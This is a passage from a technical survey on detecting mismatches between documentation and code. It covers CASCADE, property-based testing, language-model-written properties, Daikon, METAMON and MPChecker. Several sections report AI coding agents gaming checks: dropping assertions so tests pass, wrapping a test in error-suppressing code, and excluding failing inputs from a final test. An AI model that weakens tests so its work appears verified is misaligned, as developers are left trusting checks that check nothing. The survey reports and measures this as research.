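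The comparison leaves out DocPrism and METAMON, which generates tests from the code and asks a model whether the text agrees with them. It also can't show how well a current model would do if asked directly. Claude models from 2026 rarely raised false alarms in the repository audits by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, but those audits used different material.

The second program accounts for most of CASCADE's precision and also for much of its low recall:

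| Rule for raising an alarm | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the real code | 41 | 27 |
| A failed test also passes on the new code | 17 | 3 |
| In addition, no test does the reverse | 15 | 2 |

On average, about 2.4 tests per method failed on the real code, and 2 of those also failed on the new code. Most failures therefore gave no usable evidence. The last rule removed one false alarm but also two correct reports. A developer willing to read more reports could reasonably drop it, or even use the first rule alone to find nearly three times as many errors.

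### From the test set to whole projects

Precision falls from 0.88 to 0.39 because the base rate is lower in the second set. Among all 814 consistent pairs, CASCADE raised 31 false alarms, which is a specificity of 96.2%. If 1% of the documentation in a project is wrong, the formula for precision gives

0.01 × 0.21 / (0.01 × 0.21 + 0.99 × 0.038) ≈ 0.05.

In a project with 10,000 functions, CASCADE would report 21 of the 100 real errors along with about 377 false alarms.

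CASCADE did better in practice. Kiecker and colleagues ran versions of it on 34 projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with the older and weaker model GPT-4o mini. They give figures for the nine projects in which they found something worth reporting. In those projects, it checked 7,756 functions and raised 74 alarms, of which 30 were correct, a precision of 41%. It raised false alarms on 0.6% of functions, compared with 3.8% in the test set. If the lower rate held in a project where 1% of functions had wrong documentation, and recall stayed at 0.21, precision would be about 27%.

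Nobody knows the recall on these projects. A weaker model may raise fewer false alarms because more of its tests don't compile, in which case it would also miss more real errors. The 41% is also probably too high as an estimate for all 34 projects together, since the figures omit those where the tool reported nothing.

The researchers considered 17 of the 30 correct alarms too minor to report. They sent the other 13 to the developers, who had fixed 10 by publication. Some of the faults were in the code. Bogus, a C# library that generates artificial data, has a method documented as returning a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum. A rounding error made it crash when the minimum was very large. The documentation described the intended behavior, so a checker that always corrected the text would have replaced it with a description of the bug.

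Another finding was that the documentation for `set_value`, a function in the Rust finance library RustQuant, omitted the return value. The function stores a new value and returns its difference from the old one. The model wrote both the tests and its own version of the function as if it returned the new value. A human reader might well make the same assumption, so the alarm was useful. But assumptions shared by the tests and the model's code also cause false alarms, and only someone who knows what readers expect can tell which alarms are false.

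### Tests that pass without checking the sentence

A passing test supports a sentence only if the test would fail if the sentence were false. For example, testing "Does not change xs" on the already sorted list `[3, 2, 1]` doesn't support that sentence. Kiecker and colleagues attribute most of the errors that CASCADE missed to tests that didn't compile or that never tried an input for which the documentation was wrong. Trying many inputs helps with the second problem, but not if the test checks the wrong thing.

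This is a particular risk when a function depends on something outside the program. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that asks a bank to authorize a payment. It may try up to three times, but it may retry only if the previous attempt timed out. A faulty version keeps asking after the bank has agreed. Both versions return true, so a test that checks only the return value can't detect the difference.

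To check the rule about timeouts, a test needs three things:

- a mock object, which takes the place of the real bank;
- a stub, which sets the mock object's replies, here a timeout followed by an approval;
- a mock assertion, which checks how the function used the mock object.

The correct function makes two requests and the faulty one makes three, so the assertion must require exactly two. If the stub approved the first request, the test would never reach the situation the rule describes.

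Ning and colleagues removed these parts from tests for 165 Java and Python functions and had six models and three coding agents fill them in. The models worked from the code, not from documentation, so the experiment shows how well they write such tests but not how well they interpret sentences. All three agents used the model DeepSeek-v4-pro. The table compares that model on its own with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that lets the model run its tests and revise them:

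| | Tests that pass | Reference assertions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Python, model alone | 86.5% | 71.8% |
| Python, with agent | 96.0% | 36.6% |
| Java, model alone | 44.1% | 61.2% |
| Java, with agent | 88.7% | 54.0% |

Agents wrote more tests that passed than models on their own did, but fewer of their tests contained the assertions that developers had written. The difference was largest for Python, where the share of reproduced assertions fell by almost half. Agents may have replaced some of the missing assertions with equally good ones, since there is more than one way to check that a function uses another component correctly. But they were no better than models on their own at detecting faults in how functions use other components. Giving agents more time made more tests pass but did not make the tests more like the developers' versions.

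A likely reason is that the agents aimed for passing tests, and the experiment saved an agent's work only when all its tests passed. An agent can make a failing test pass by deleting an assertion, but never by adding one. An agent that checks documentation has the same incentive if it is told to produce passing tests.

Ning and colleagues measured fault detection by planting small errors in each function, such as repeating a call, omitting one or swapping two, and checking whether the tests failed. Running a test on two versions of a program, one for which a sentence is true and one for which it is false, could similarly show whether the test checks that sentence. For "Does not change xs", the two versions could be a `mean_top` that sorts a copy of the list and the current `mean_top`. A test with `[3, 1, 2]` passes on the first and fails on the second, but a test with `[3, 2, 1]` passes on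 both, so it doesn't check the sentence. CASCADE doesn't detect such tests, because it writes its second program only after a test has failed.

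## Testing general claims on many generated inputs

The claim "does not change xs" applies to every list, but a test usually tries only one. In property-based testing, the tester writes a property, a statement meant to hold for every valid input, and describes what valid inputs look like. A program then generates many inputs and looks for a counterexample, an input for which the property is false.

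### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool of the same name for the programming language Haskell. The user writes each property as an ordinary function that returns true or false. A generator supplies random values of the right type, and QuickCheck tries 100 of them by default. For example, reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. To show a failing property, Claessen and Hughes left the order unchanged, and QuickCheck found a counterexample on the first try, the lists `[2]` and `[-2, 1]`.

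Many properties hold only under a condition. Inserting a number into a sorted list should leave the list sorted, but the property doesn't apply to unsorted lists. QuickCheck can generate random lists and discard the unsorted ones. The insertion function passed 100 such tests, but in one run 81 of the 100 lists had at most one element. Lists that short are always sorted, while most longer ones are not, so the condition had removed nearly all the interesting cases. Claessen and Hughes warn of a "false sense of security" and recommend a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

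They also found that the errors were split about evenly among the generators, the properties and the programs, so a failed test often came from a mistake in the test.

Random counterexamples can be large and hard to understand. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to look for a smaller counterexample whenever it found one, a step now called shrinking. The most widely known tool for Python is Hypothesis, released in early 2015, according to Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019). When Hypothesis finds a failing input, it stops generating new ones and starts to shrink. MacIver and Donaldson (2020) explain in *Test-case reduction via test-case generation* that it simplifies the sequence of random choices that produced the input and reruns the generator, rather than editing the input directly, so each smaller input still obeys the generator's rules. In an example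 from its documentation, Hypothesis shrinks the list `[64]` in steps to `[1]`, the smallest list that still fails.

### Three sentences as properties

This Hypothesis test checks the claim that `mean_top` leaves its list alone:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1), st.data())
def test_xs_unchanged(xs, data):
    k = data.draw(st.integers(1, len(xs)))
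    before = list(xs)
    mean_top(xs, k)
    assert xs == before
```

The line that starts with `@given` asks for non-empty lists of whole numbers. The test draws a `k` that suits each list, copies the list, calls the function and compares the list with the copy. The other two sentences of the docstring need different generators and different checks:

| Sentence | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
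| Return the mean of the k largest values in xs. | For every non-empty list and every k from 1 to its length, the result equals the mean of the k numbers obtained by repeatedly removing the maximum from a copy. | Holds |
| Raises ValueError if k exceeds the length of xs. | For every list and every k above its length, the call raises ValueError. | Fails: `[0]` with k = 2 returns 0.0 |
| Does not change xs. | For every non-empty list and every k from 1 to its length, the list equals a copy made before the call. | Fails: `[1, 2]` becomes `[2, 1]` |

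The second property also fails when the list is empty, which the earlier example with `k` = 5 could not show. `mean_top` then divides by zero and raises a ZeroDivisionError, even when `k` is 1. Someone writing examples by hand could easily forget the empty list, but Hypothesis includes it unless the author rules it out.

The third property fails only for lists that are not already in descending order. If a list contains *m* different numbers in random order, the chance that it is already descending is 1/*m*!, which is one in two for two numbers and one in 120 for five. Almost any generator of random lists will therefore produce a counterexample to the sentence within a few tries, and Hypothesis should shrink it to something like `[0, 1]`. But if the author wants realistic data and generates tables of high scores, best first, every test will pass, however many the author runs.

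### How many inputs are enough

Let *p* be the probability that a generated input reveals the error. If the inputs are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

probability of finding the error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that reveal the error | Found with 100 inputs | Found with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Almost certain |
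| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Hypothesis also tries 100 inputs by default. The Hypothesis documentation describes 100 as a compromise for tests that run often, and tens of thousands as reasonable for a one-off test. It reports that Hypothesis found new bugs in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, after several million inputs.

The formula also shows how much a series of passes is worth. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which *n* passes in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

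(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 passes, *p* is probably below 3%, and after 10,000, below 0.03%. These bounds apply only to the distribution the generator draws from. Ten thousand passes on tables of high scores show that such tables rarely or never reveal an error in `mean_top`, but they provide no evidence about a month of temperatures in date order. The formulas are also approximations for Hypothesis, because it adapts its search and favors certain values, such as the ends of a range.

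### Properties written by language models

Few programmers write properties. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) counted 222 packages that depended on Hypothesis among the 180,000 in Python's public package index. Documentation is far more common, so they asked three language models to derive properties from the documentation of 40 functions and methods in ten Python libraries, without providing the code.

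The best results came from GPT-4 when it first listed up to five properties and then wrote a test for each. Of its 733 tests, 55% ran without crashing and 42% also passed on 1,000 generated inputs.

Vikram and colleagues assumed that a failed check meant a bad test, not a bug in the library. This is sensible for measuring how well models write tests for mature software, but a tool that checks documentation can't discard its failures, because they are its evidence that the documentation may be wrong. People reviewed 219 individual checks and judged 21% of them to be wrong, which gives the assumption some support. Many of the mistakes concerned rare cases. For instance, GPT-4 wrote a check that required the year of a date's numbered week to be the same as the calendar year or one year later, but 1 January 2021 belongs to week 53 of 2020.

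To find out whether passing tests checked anything useful, the researchers had GPT-4 list five properties for each function and write altered versions that violated them. A test covered a property if it passed on the real function and failed on a version altered to violate that property. GPT-4's tests covered 20.5% of the 200 properties. That figure is rough, partly because the list contained mistakes. One listed property was that the running totals returned by `numpy.cumsum` never decrease, which is false if the input contains a negative number after the first position.

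Unlike the models in that experiment, the Claude Opus 4.1 agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) runs the tests it writes. It reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties and writes Hypothesis tests for them. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the cause is a real bug or a bad test, and revises bad tests. It also re-examines tests that pass. In one case it found that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors, and the test failed once the agent removed the wrapper. The prompt allows only properties that are stated in the code's docstrings or comments, or implied by the way other code uses it.

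The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers judged 28 of 50 sampled reports (56%) to be valid and 16 (32%) to be worth reporting. Of the 21 reports that a model ranked highest, 18 (86%) were valid.

The 56% validity rate applies only to the top 80% of the 984 reports, as scored by Opus 4.1, from which the researchers drew the 50 at random. If none of the reports in the bottom fifth were valid, the overall rate would be about 45%. (*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later blog post by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, calls the 50 "manually selected", but the paper describes the random draw in detail.) The sample is also small, giving a 95% confidence interval of 42 to 70%, and the two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their judgments.

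The 86% comes from a second scoring system that the researchers designed after reading the sample. It picks out a small group of reports that a busy developer could mostly trust, but the other 963 probably include several hundred valid reports.

One of the bugs, in an Amazon tool's `item_hash` function, resembles the one in `mean_top`. The function was supposed to compute an identifying value for its input. It called `sort` on a list and used what `sort` returned, which is always `None`, so all lists got the same value. The agent found this by testing whether different inputs give different results.

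In another case, the agent tested the property that a function called `easter()` always returns a Sunday. It found years in which the function didn't, but the developers replied that this was intended because the function can use the older Julian calendar, so the error was in the property.

### Recall on planted faults

Nobody knows how many bugs that agent missed. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 faults, grouped into 100 problems, in 40 Python libraries so that misses could be counted. They chose faults that the libraries' own tests didn't catch and that, in most cases, ordinary random inputs rarely trigger. Each fault makes the code violate its documentation, so an agent that reads the documentation carefully can work out which inputs to try. A fault counts as found if at least one of the agent's tests fails on the faulty library and passes when only that fault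 is fixed.

The researchers gave each model two kinds of instructions. One asked for a test that fails because of a problem in the library. The other asked for Hypothesis tests of everything in the documentation and listed useful kinds of properties. These are five of the nine models:

| Model | Faults found, open request | Faults found, property request | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
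| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

Opus 4.8 gained the most from the full prompt because it had taken the open request literally. With that request, it found at least one fault in 97% of the problems but usually stopped there, and it found every fault in only 12%. A shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation, without listing kinds of properties, worked as well as the full one. If asked to find an error in a manual, such a model would probably also stop after the first one, so the prompt should ask it to test every statement.

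These figures give little information about false alarms. A test that fails on both the faulty and the repaired library doesn't lower a model's recall, but in a documentation checker it would flag a correct sentence as wrong. The researchers dropped problems that two models had both solved completely in a trial, which makes the remaining faults harder than average in one respect. They are easier in another, because by design a property can expose every one of them.

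Jing and colleagues also sorted 160 of the misses under the property request by cause. In 31% of them, the agent had filtered out the inputs that would have revealed the fault. For example, one fault affected only pairs of equal values, but the agent's test began with `assume(val1 != val2)`, which makes Hypothesis discard those pairs. In another 31%, the generator's range was wrong. For example, a test of a cache's expiry time drew whole numbers of any size, so it almost never hit the exact second at which the cache failed. More inputs can help with a wrong range, which makes *p* in the formula above tiny, but not with a filter that makes *p* zero.

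More inputs also don't help if a test never makes the call that triggers the fault. One of the two faults that no model found reliably was in a library for bidirectional dictionaries. When the `update` method received another bidirectional dictionary, it replaced the existing contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of inputs reveal this once a test makes that call, but the agents rarely made it.

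### From Python libraries to compilers and databases

Tests of Python libraries are relatively easy to write because they can call a function directly. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried the same methods on ten programs of five kinds: the deep learning libraries JAX and PyTorch, the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB, the system programs OpenSSH and cronie, the compilers GCC and Clang, and vLLM and SGLang, which run language models for many users. Many of these programs take text in their own language, such as database queries. They compared Maaz and colleagues' agent with Vikram and colleagues' prompts, using Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3-Flash.

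A property can be complex to test, as with cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday, so a job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a generator of valid schedules and a 92-line Python program that calculated the right times from the manual. It then compared these times with the output of `cronnext`, which lists a cronie job's upcoming runs. For `*/2`, `cronnext` also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

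The agent's tests ran more of the code than the prompts' tests in seven of the ten programs with Opus 5 and in all ten with GLM-5.3-Flash. Most failures were still false alarms. Of 30 distinct failures sampled from each set of Opus 5 tests, 9 of the agent's and 4 of the prompts' were real. These samples are too small to show that the agent was better. The agent's rate of 30% is close to the third that Claessen and Hughes reported for their own tests, although they counted errors of all kinds, not failures.

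The researchers then used the agent with Opus 5 for a longer search. A model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Of their 180 reports, 44 were for bugs that others had already reported. Developers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, and 68 were pending. The low rejection rate reflects a lot of filtering by the model and the researchers.

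Of the 180 bugs, 24 were crashes or similar failures. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a source for the correct behavior. That source was usually the documentation, which stated the property being checked in 78% of a sample of 500 of the agent's tests. Many of the bugs therefore also contradicted a statement in the documentation. A model labeled the source of each property, and a second model agreed in 75% of the cases both examined.

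Fuzzers, tools that generate inputs mainly to cause crashes, reached more of the compilers' code than the agent did. One fuzzer, MetaMut, found 23 compiler crashes, while the agent found 4. But these fuzzers don't check whether the compilers' behavior matches the manual. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a fuzzer generating the inputs and a language model supplying the properties to check.

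### When a passing property says little about the sentence

A property can be true but weaker than the sentence it came from. For example, a common test of a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so a function that sorted the list but lost half the elements would pass. For `mean_top`, a model might check that the result lies between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. That would also be true of a function that averaged the whole list, so the property doesn't check the word "largest".

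Properties copied from the code are harder to notice. A model that reads `mean_top` can see that a large `k` selects the whole list, and might test that the function then returns the mean of all the numbers. That test would pass on every input even though it contradicts the docstring. In the multi-domain study, 14% of the tests checked properties stated in the code rather than the documentation, and the share rose to 38% in programs that run language models. A related mistake is to use the faulty library to check itself, which caused about 14% of the misses that Jing and colleagues examined. One test wrote a calendar file and read it back with the same library, so an error in the library could affect both sides of the comparison.

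False alarms often come from inputs the function was never meant to accept. In the experiment by Vikram and colleagues, GPT-4 tested Python's `timedelta` type with more days than it can store. For `mean_top`, a generator of decimal numbers may include NaN, which doesn't equal itself, so a comparison with the expected mean can fail even when both sides are NaN. The docstring doesn't mention NaN or require `k` to be at least 1. Whoever writes the generator has to decide whether to allow `k` = 0, and a failure on that input may mean that the test is bad or that the docstring is missing a sentence.

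An agent that revises its tests can make the opposite mistake and exclude inputs that matter. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges data, the agent in the multi-domain study found a failure when there were no dimensions to rearrange. It reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated such calls, so it would pass. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude.

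Some sentences make no testable claim, such as "May reorder xs" or an explanation of why the function sorts in place. A model told to produce a property for every sentence may invent properties for these. The prompt by Maaz and colleagues lets the agent stop and report that it found no testable properties. A checker should list such sentences as untested, since counting them as passed would reward vague writing.

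Other sentences describe behavior that isn't visible in the program's output. For example, cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it read a given line. The agent tested this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings per file. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so that cronie would report an error only if it read that line as another setting.

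## Inferring a specification from the program

A checker can also start from the program. It first runs or analyzes the program to derive a precise statement of what the program does, then compares that statement with the documentation. Researchers call the first step specification mining. For `mean_top`, a few recorded calls are enough to suggest that `xs` is always in descending order afterwards. This rule, found without using the docstring, conflicts with the docstring's sentence "Does not change xs".

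Mining can find behavior that the documentation doesn't mention. Its main weakness is that a mined specification describes the program as it is, including any bugs.

### Rules for the order of calls

Some functions work only if a program calls them in the right order. A server, for instance, communicates through sockets, which are endpoints of network connections. It has to create a socket, prepare it with `bind` and `listen`, accept each connection, exchange data and finally close everything it opened. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, built a tool that learns such rules from running programs:

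1. It records each call with its arguments and result.
2. It links each call that produces a value to the later calls that use the value. If `socket` returns 7 and `bind` then receives 7, the two calls belong together.
3. It collects small groups of linked calls and replaces the actual values with standard names, so that groups for different sockets look alike.
4. It summarizes the groups as a state machine, a diagram of which call can follow which, and deletes steps that rarely occur.

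A programmer then inspects the diagram. Deleting the rare steps relies on the paper's assumption that "common behavior is often correct behavior". In its example, a server closes its main socket in most runs but leaves it open when a rare condition makes it stop early. The tool can still learn that `close` comes last, and a verification tool can then search every path through the code for violations.

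More data doesn't make such a rule certain. Suppose the recorded servers accepted one, two or three connections before closing. These runs fit both "any number of connections" and "at most three". Further runs may raise the limit, but they can't show that there isn't one. Ammons and colleagues cite a theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can always identify rules of this kind from correct examples alone, even with an endless supply. Their tool therefore looks for a compact rule that fits the data well, with no guarantee that it is right. Gabel and Su write in *Testing Mined Specifications* that false specifications are a common problem for existing miners.

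Frequency is useful evidence when many people have written code that calls the same functions, since they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. iComment similarly used counts to decide whether a comment about locks was wrong. Counts are much less informative about a single function. `mean_top` reorders every list that isn't already in descending order, so reordering is its common behavior whether or not the author intended it.

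### Daikon: propose many rules and drop the violated ones

An invariant is a property that holds every time a program reaches a certain point, such as the end of a function. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that finds probable invariants by elimination. Daikon has a list of templates, such as "*x* is constant", "*x* lies between *a* and *b*" and "*y* is a linear function of *x*". It also checks whether arrays are sorted, according to *DesCert* (2022), a report on software certification.

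*Proving or Disproving likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning* divides Daikon's process into four steps. Daikon modifies the program to record variables' values, runs the program's tests, fills in the templates with every suitable combination of variables, and checks each resulting candidate against the recorded values. It reports the candidates that no run violated.

The Daikon user manual (2025) gives examples for Java, C, C++ and several other languages, but not for Python. The same method is easy to apply to `mean_top` by hand, starting from three recorded calls:

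| Call | `xs` afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `mean_top([3, 1, 2], 2)` | `[3, 2, 1]` | 2.5 |
| `mean_top([4, 8, 6], 1)` | `[8, 6, 4]` | 8.0 |
| `mean_top([5, 9, 7], 3)` | `[9, 7, 5]` | 7.0 |

These are some of the candidates that templates could produce:

| Candidate | In the three runs | For all lists of whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| After the call, `xs` is in descending order | Never violated | True |
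| `xs` has the same length before and after | Never violated | True |
| `xs` is the same before and after | Violated by the first run | False |
| The result equals the first item of `xs` afterwards | Violated by the first run | False |
| `xs` contains three numbers | Never violated | False |
| All numbers in `xs` are positive | Never violated | False |
| `k` is at most the length of `xs` | Never violated | False |

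The first candidate and the inputs together refute the docstring. If the call doesn't change `xs`, and `xs` is in descending order afterward, then it must have been in descending order before the call, but `[3, 1, 2]` was not.

The third candidate is the docstring's own claim, and the first run violates it. Daikon would drop it, because it reports only candidates that hold. The dropped candidates are better evidence for checking documentation, because a single violation refutes a claim. The remaining candidates are more useful for repairing the docstring, which should say "sorts xs in descending order" if the author wants to keep the behavior.

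### Invariants that hold because the runs were few

The last three candidates in the table hold only because of the chosen inputs. Two are obviously wrong, but "`k` is at most the length of `xs`" looks like a sensible restriction. A writer who trusted it might add to the docstring that `k` must not exceed the length. Comparing this restriction with the existing sentence about ValueError would reveal no conflict, even though the existing sentence is false.

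Even a long record of calls may contain no violation of this candidate if normal use rarely passes a `k` above the length. Daikon also tries so many candidates that some false ones are likely to remain. It filters out those without enough statistical support, but a small set of tests can still leave many false ones. In *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014), Daikon proposed 62 invariants for the loop in a binary search, and most were invalid because the initial tests covered too few situations.

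False invariants are useful for showing what is missing from the tests, as Ernst (2000) points out in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants*. For example, a programmer who sees the false invariant "`xs` contains three numbers" can add tests with lists of other lengths. Property-based testing can cover many of these missing cases by generating inputs to try to violate each candidate invariant.

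Conversely, if every recorded list happened to be in descending order already, the reported invariants would still include "`xs` is the same before and after", which would seem to confirm the docstring.

Templates also limit what Daikon can find. A rule such as "the result is the mean of the `k` largest values" is too specific for a general list of templates, so the main sentence of the docstring would go unchecked. A language model can propose rules without templates, but it also proposes many bad ones. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) tested models by asking them to insert assertions into correct programs. The assertions by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, scored 63% for holding in correct runs and 26% for rejecting faulty versions of the programs. Running the program removes false assertions, as in Daikon, but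 not trivial ones such as "the list has at least zero items".

### METAMON: recorded results judged by a model

Comparing an invariant with a sentence still requires someone, or something, to interpret the sentence. Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, give that job to a language model, but they show it single results instead of general rules:

1. EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, looks for inputs that exercise as much of a method as possible. It writes tests that record the current results as the expected ones.
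2. GPT-3.5 reads the method's documentation and one of the tests, but not the code inside the method. It labels the recorded result correct, incorrect or undecidable.
3. The tool reverses the test, for example by changing "equals" to "does not equal", and asks again. The answer should now be the opposite.
4. It asks each version five times and combines the ten answers.

The model's task in step 2 is easier than finding an error in code, because EvoSuite has already run the method. In the paper's example, `getPackageName` should return the part of a class name that identifies its package. A planted bug cuts off the first letter, so "line.separator" gives "ine" instead of "line". EvoSuite records "ine" as the expected result, and the model only has to detect that "ine" doesn't match the description.

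Each answer counts as +1 if it implies that the recorded result fits the documentation, −1 if it implies a conflict, and 0 if the model can't decide. The score is

score = (sum of the ten answers) / 10,

which ranges from −1 to 1. A Python version of METAMON could work well for the sentence about ValueError in `mean_top`. It would record that `mean_top([3, 1, 2], 5)` returns 2.0, and the docstring clearly rules that out. It would ignore the undocumented ZeroDivisionError, though, because METAMON discards tests that expect an exception.

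To measure accuracy, Lee and colleagues planted small bugs in documented methods from five Java projects and had EvoSuite record the results. They then ran the recorded tests on the versions without the planted bugs. A test that failed there had captured faulty behavior. The final set had 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half of them with faulty results. Lowering the score needed for an alarm makes the tool more precise but costs much of its recall:

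| Alarm if the score is at most | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| −0.4 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| −1 | Close to 1 | 0.01 |

These precisions hold only when half of the results are faulty. If 2% of recorded results conflicted with the documentation, a precision of 0.72 would fall to about 0.05, and one of 0.93 to about 0.2.

Most pairs scored exactly 0, because the model couldn't decide or gave answers that canceled out. One cause was vague documentation. For instance, the description of `javascriptEscape` mentions "special characters" without listing them, so nobody could tell from it whether a given output is right.

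The reversed question made a large difference. With the original question alone, a negative score was no better than chance at identifying faulty results. The reversed question alone ranked them almost as well as both questions together, so the benefit may come more from the negative wording than from comparing the two answers.

The researchers also examined the 21 faulty results that the model had most confidently accepted. In 16 cases the cause was poor reasoning, such as the claim that one half is less than one third. GPT-4 did better on such cases, and current models would probably avoid most of these errors.

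The researchers built every faulty pair from correct documentation and incorrect code. A METAMON alarm means only that the two disagree, and in a real project either could be wrong.

### MPChecker: rules about several parameters

Functions in data science libraries can have dozens of parameters, some of which make sense only in certain combinations. Random tests may never try the combination that matters. *Identifying Multi-parameter Constraint Errors in Python Data Science Library API Documentation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025; a different team from DocPrism's) introduces MPChecker, which derives the rules for valid combinations from the code by symbolic execution.

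Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions under which a program takes each path. For example, a function that starts by raising an error when `k` exceeds `n` has one path for `k` > `n`, which ends in the error, and at least one for `k` ≤ `n`. MPChecker runs a function on actual values, records the conditions along the path, and uses a solver to find values that lead down a different path. It repeats this to cover as many paths as possible. GPT-4 finds the sentences in the documentation that link several parameters and translates each one into a logical formula. The solver then checks whether each formula is compatible with the path conditions.

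One error was in statsmodels, a statistics library. The documentation of `AutoReg` described when a user who supplies a certain optional object gets a warning. According to the text, this happened if `trend` was not "n" *and* `seasonal` was not False. The code used "or":

| `trend` | `seasonal` | Warning according to the text | Warning in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| "n" | False | No | No |
| Other | False | No | Yes |
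| "n" | True | No | Yes |
| Other | True | Yes | Yes |

The tool also reported a sentence in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library. According to that sentence, `SpectralClustering` ignores the parameter `gamma` for one setting of another parameter, `affinity`. The code also ignores `gamma` for two other settings of `affinity`. The researchers call this an inconsistency, but the sentence is true, so it is better described as incomplete.

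A model can make small mistakes in translating a sentence, such as misspelling a parameter's name or reversing a comparison, and a strict check would then report an error that isn't in the documentation. MPChecker allows for this by measuring how similar each part of the formula is to the nearest condition in the code. For two conditions, such as `k < 10` and `k <= 10`, the similarity is

similarity = *a* × (match of names) + *b* × (match of operators) + *a* × (match of values),

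where 2*a* + *b* = 1. Names and values match to the extent that their spelling does. The match is 0.82 between "<" and "<=" and 0.5 between "<" and ">". To calculate a score for the whole formula, the tool replaces each part with the nearest condition from a path and checks whether the result is compatible with that path. A compatible path contributes the similarity *s*, an incompatible one contributes 1 − *s*, and the score is the average over all paths.

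This tolerance may also cause the tool to miss errors in the documentation, because a writer can confuse "<" with "<=" just as the model can.

*Detecting Multi-Parameter Constraint Inconsistencies in Python Data Science Libraries* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the results in detail. The researchers collected 72 real constraints from four libraries and altered them to produce a set of 216, of which 126 no longer matched the code. The tool found 117 of the 126. Without its tolerance for vague words and small mistakes, it found 87. The paper calls this 92.8% precision, but the figure for the full tool is recall, because it is the share of existing errors that the tool found. The paper also mentions two false positives. If there were no others, precision was 117 out of 119, or 98%, though on a set in which most constraints were wrong.

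GPT-4 on its own found only 7 of the 126 when it received the documentation and code, and 52 when it received the extracted constraints. The scoring was strict, and GPT-4 often reached the right verdict but gave a poor reason for it. The model is also far behind current ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether symbolic execution is still necessary.

Most of the nine misses involved calls to other functions, which MPChecker replaces with unknown values to keep the number of paths manageable. This replacement also caused false alarms. The researchers reported 14 inconsistencies to the developers of several libraries, who confirmed 11. In two of the other three, the code enforced the documented rule in another file. The third came from an ambiguous sentence that the developers had meant differently.

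### When the program is what needs fixing

Even with a perfect specification miner, a mismatch doesn't show whether the text or the program is wrong. Tools that check code against inferred specifications have a similar problem. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, Li and Song (2026) had language models infer conditions for C functions, such as a requirement that the caller has not already freed a piece of memory. They note that when such a check fails, the code may be faulty or the specification may lack an assumption.

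A language model that writes a docstring from code is a specification miner too, and it has an advantage over Daikon. It can use a function's name and surroundings to guess what the author wanted. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tested how often that works. They gave models 318 Java methods with real bugs from 17 projects. The prompt asked for an analysis of possible bugs and then for a docstring that described a correct version of the method. Two people compared the docstrings by two of the models with the developers' fixes:

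| The docstring describes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| The bug, as if it were intended | 48 (15%) | 66 (21%) |
| The corrected behavior | 198 (62%) | 151 (47%) |
| Neither | 72 (23%) | 101 (32%) |

15 to 21% of the docstrings preserved the bug even though the prompt warned that there might be one. An ordinary request for documentation contains no such warning, so the rate would probably be higher. The bugs and their fixes have also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the corrected code in training.

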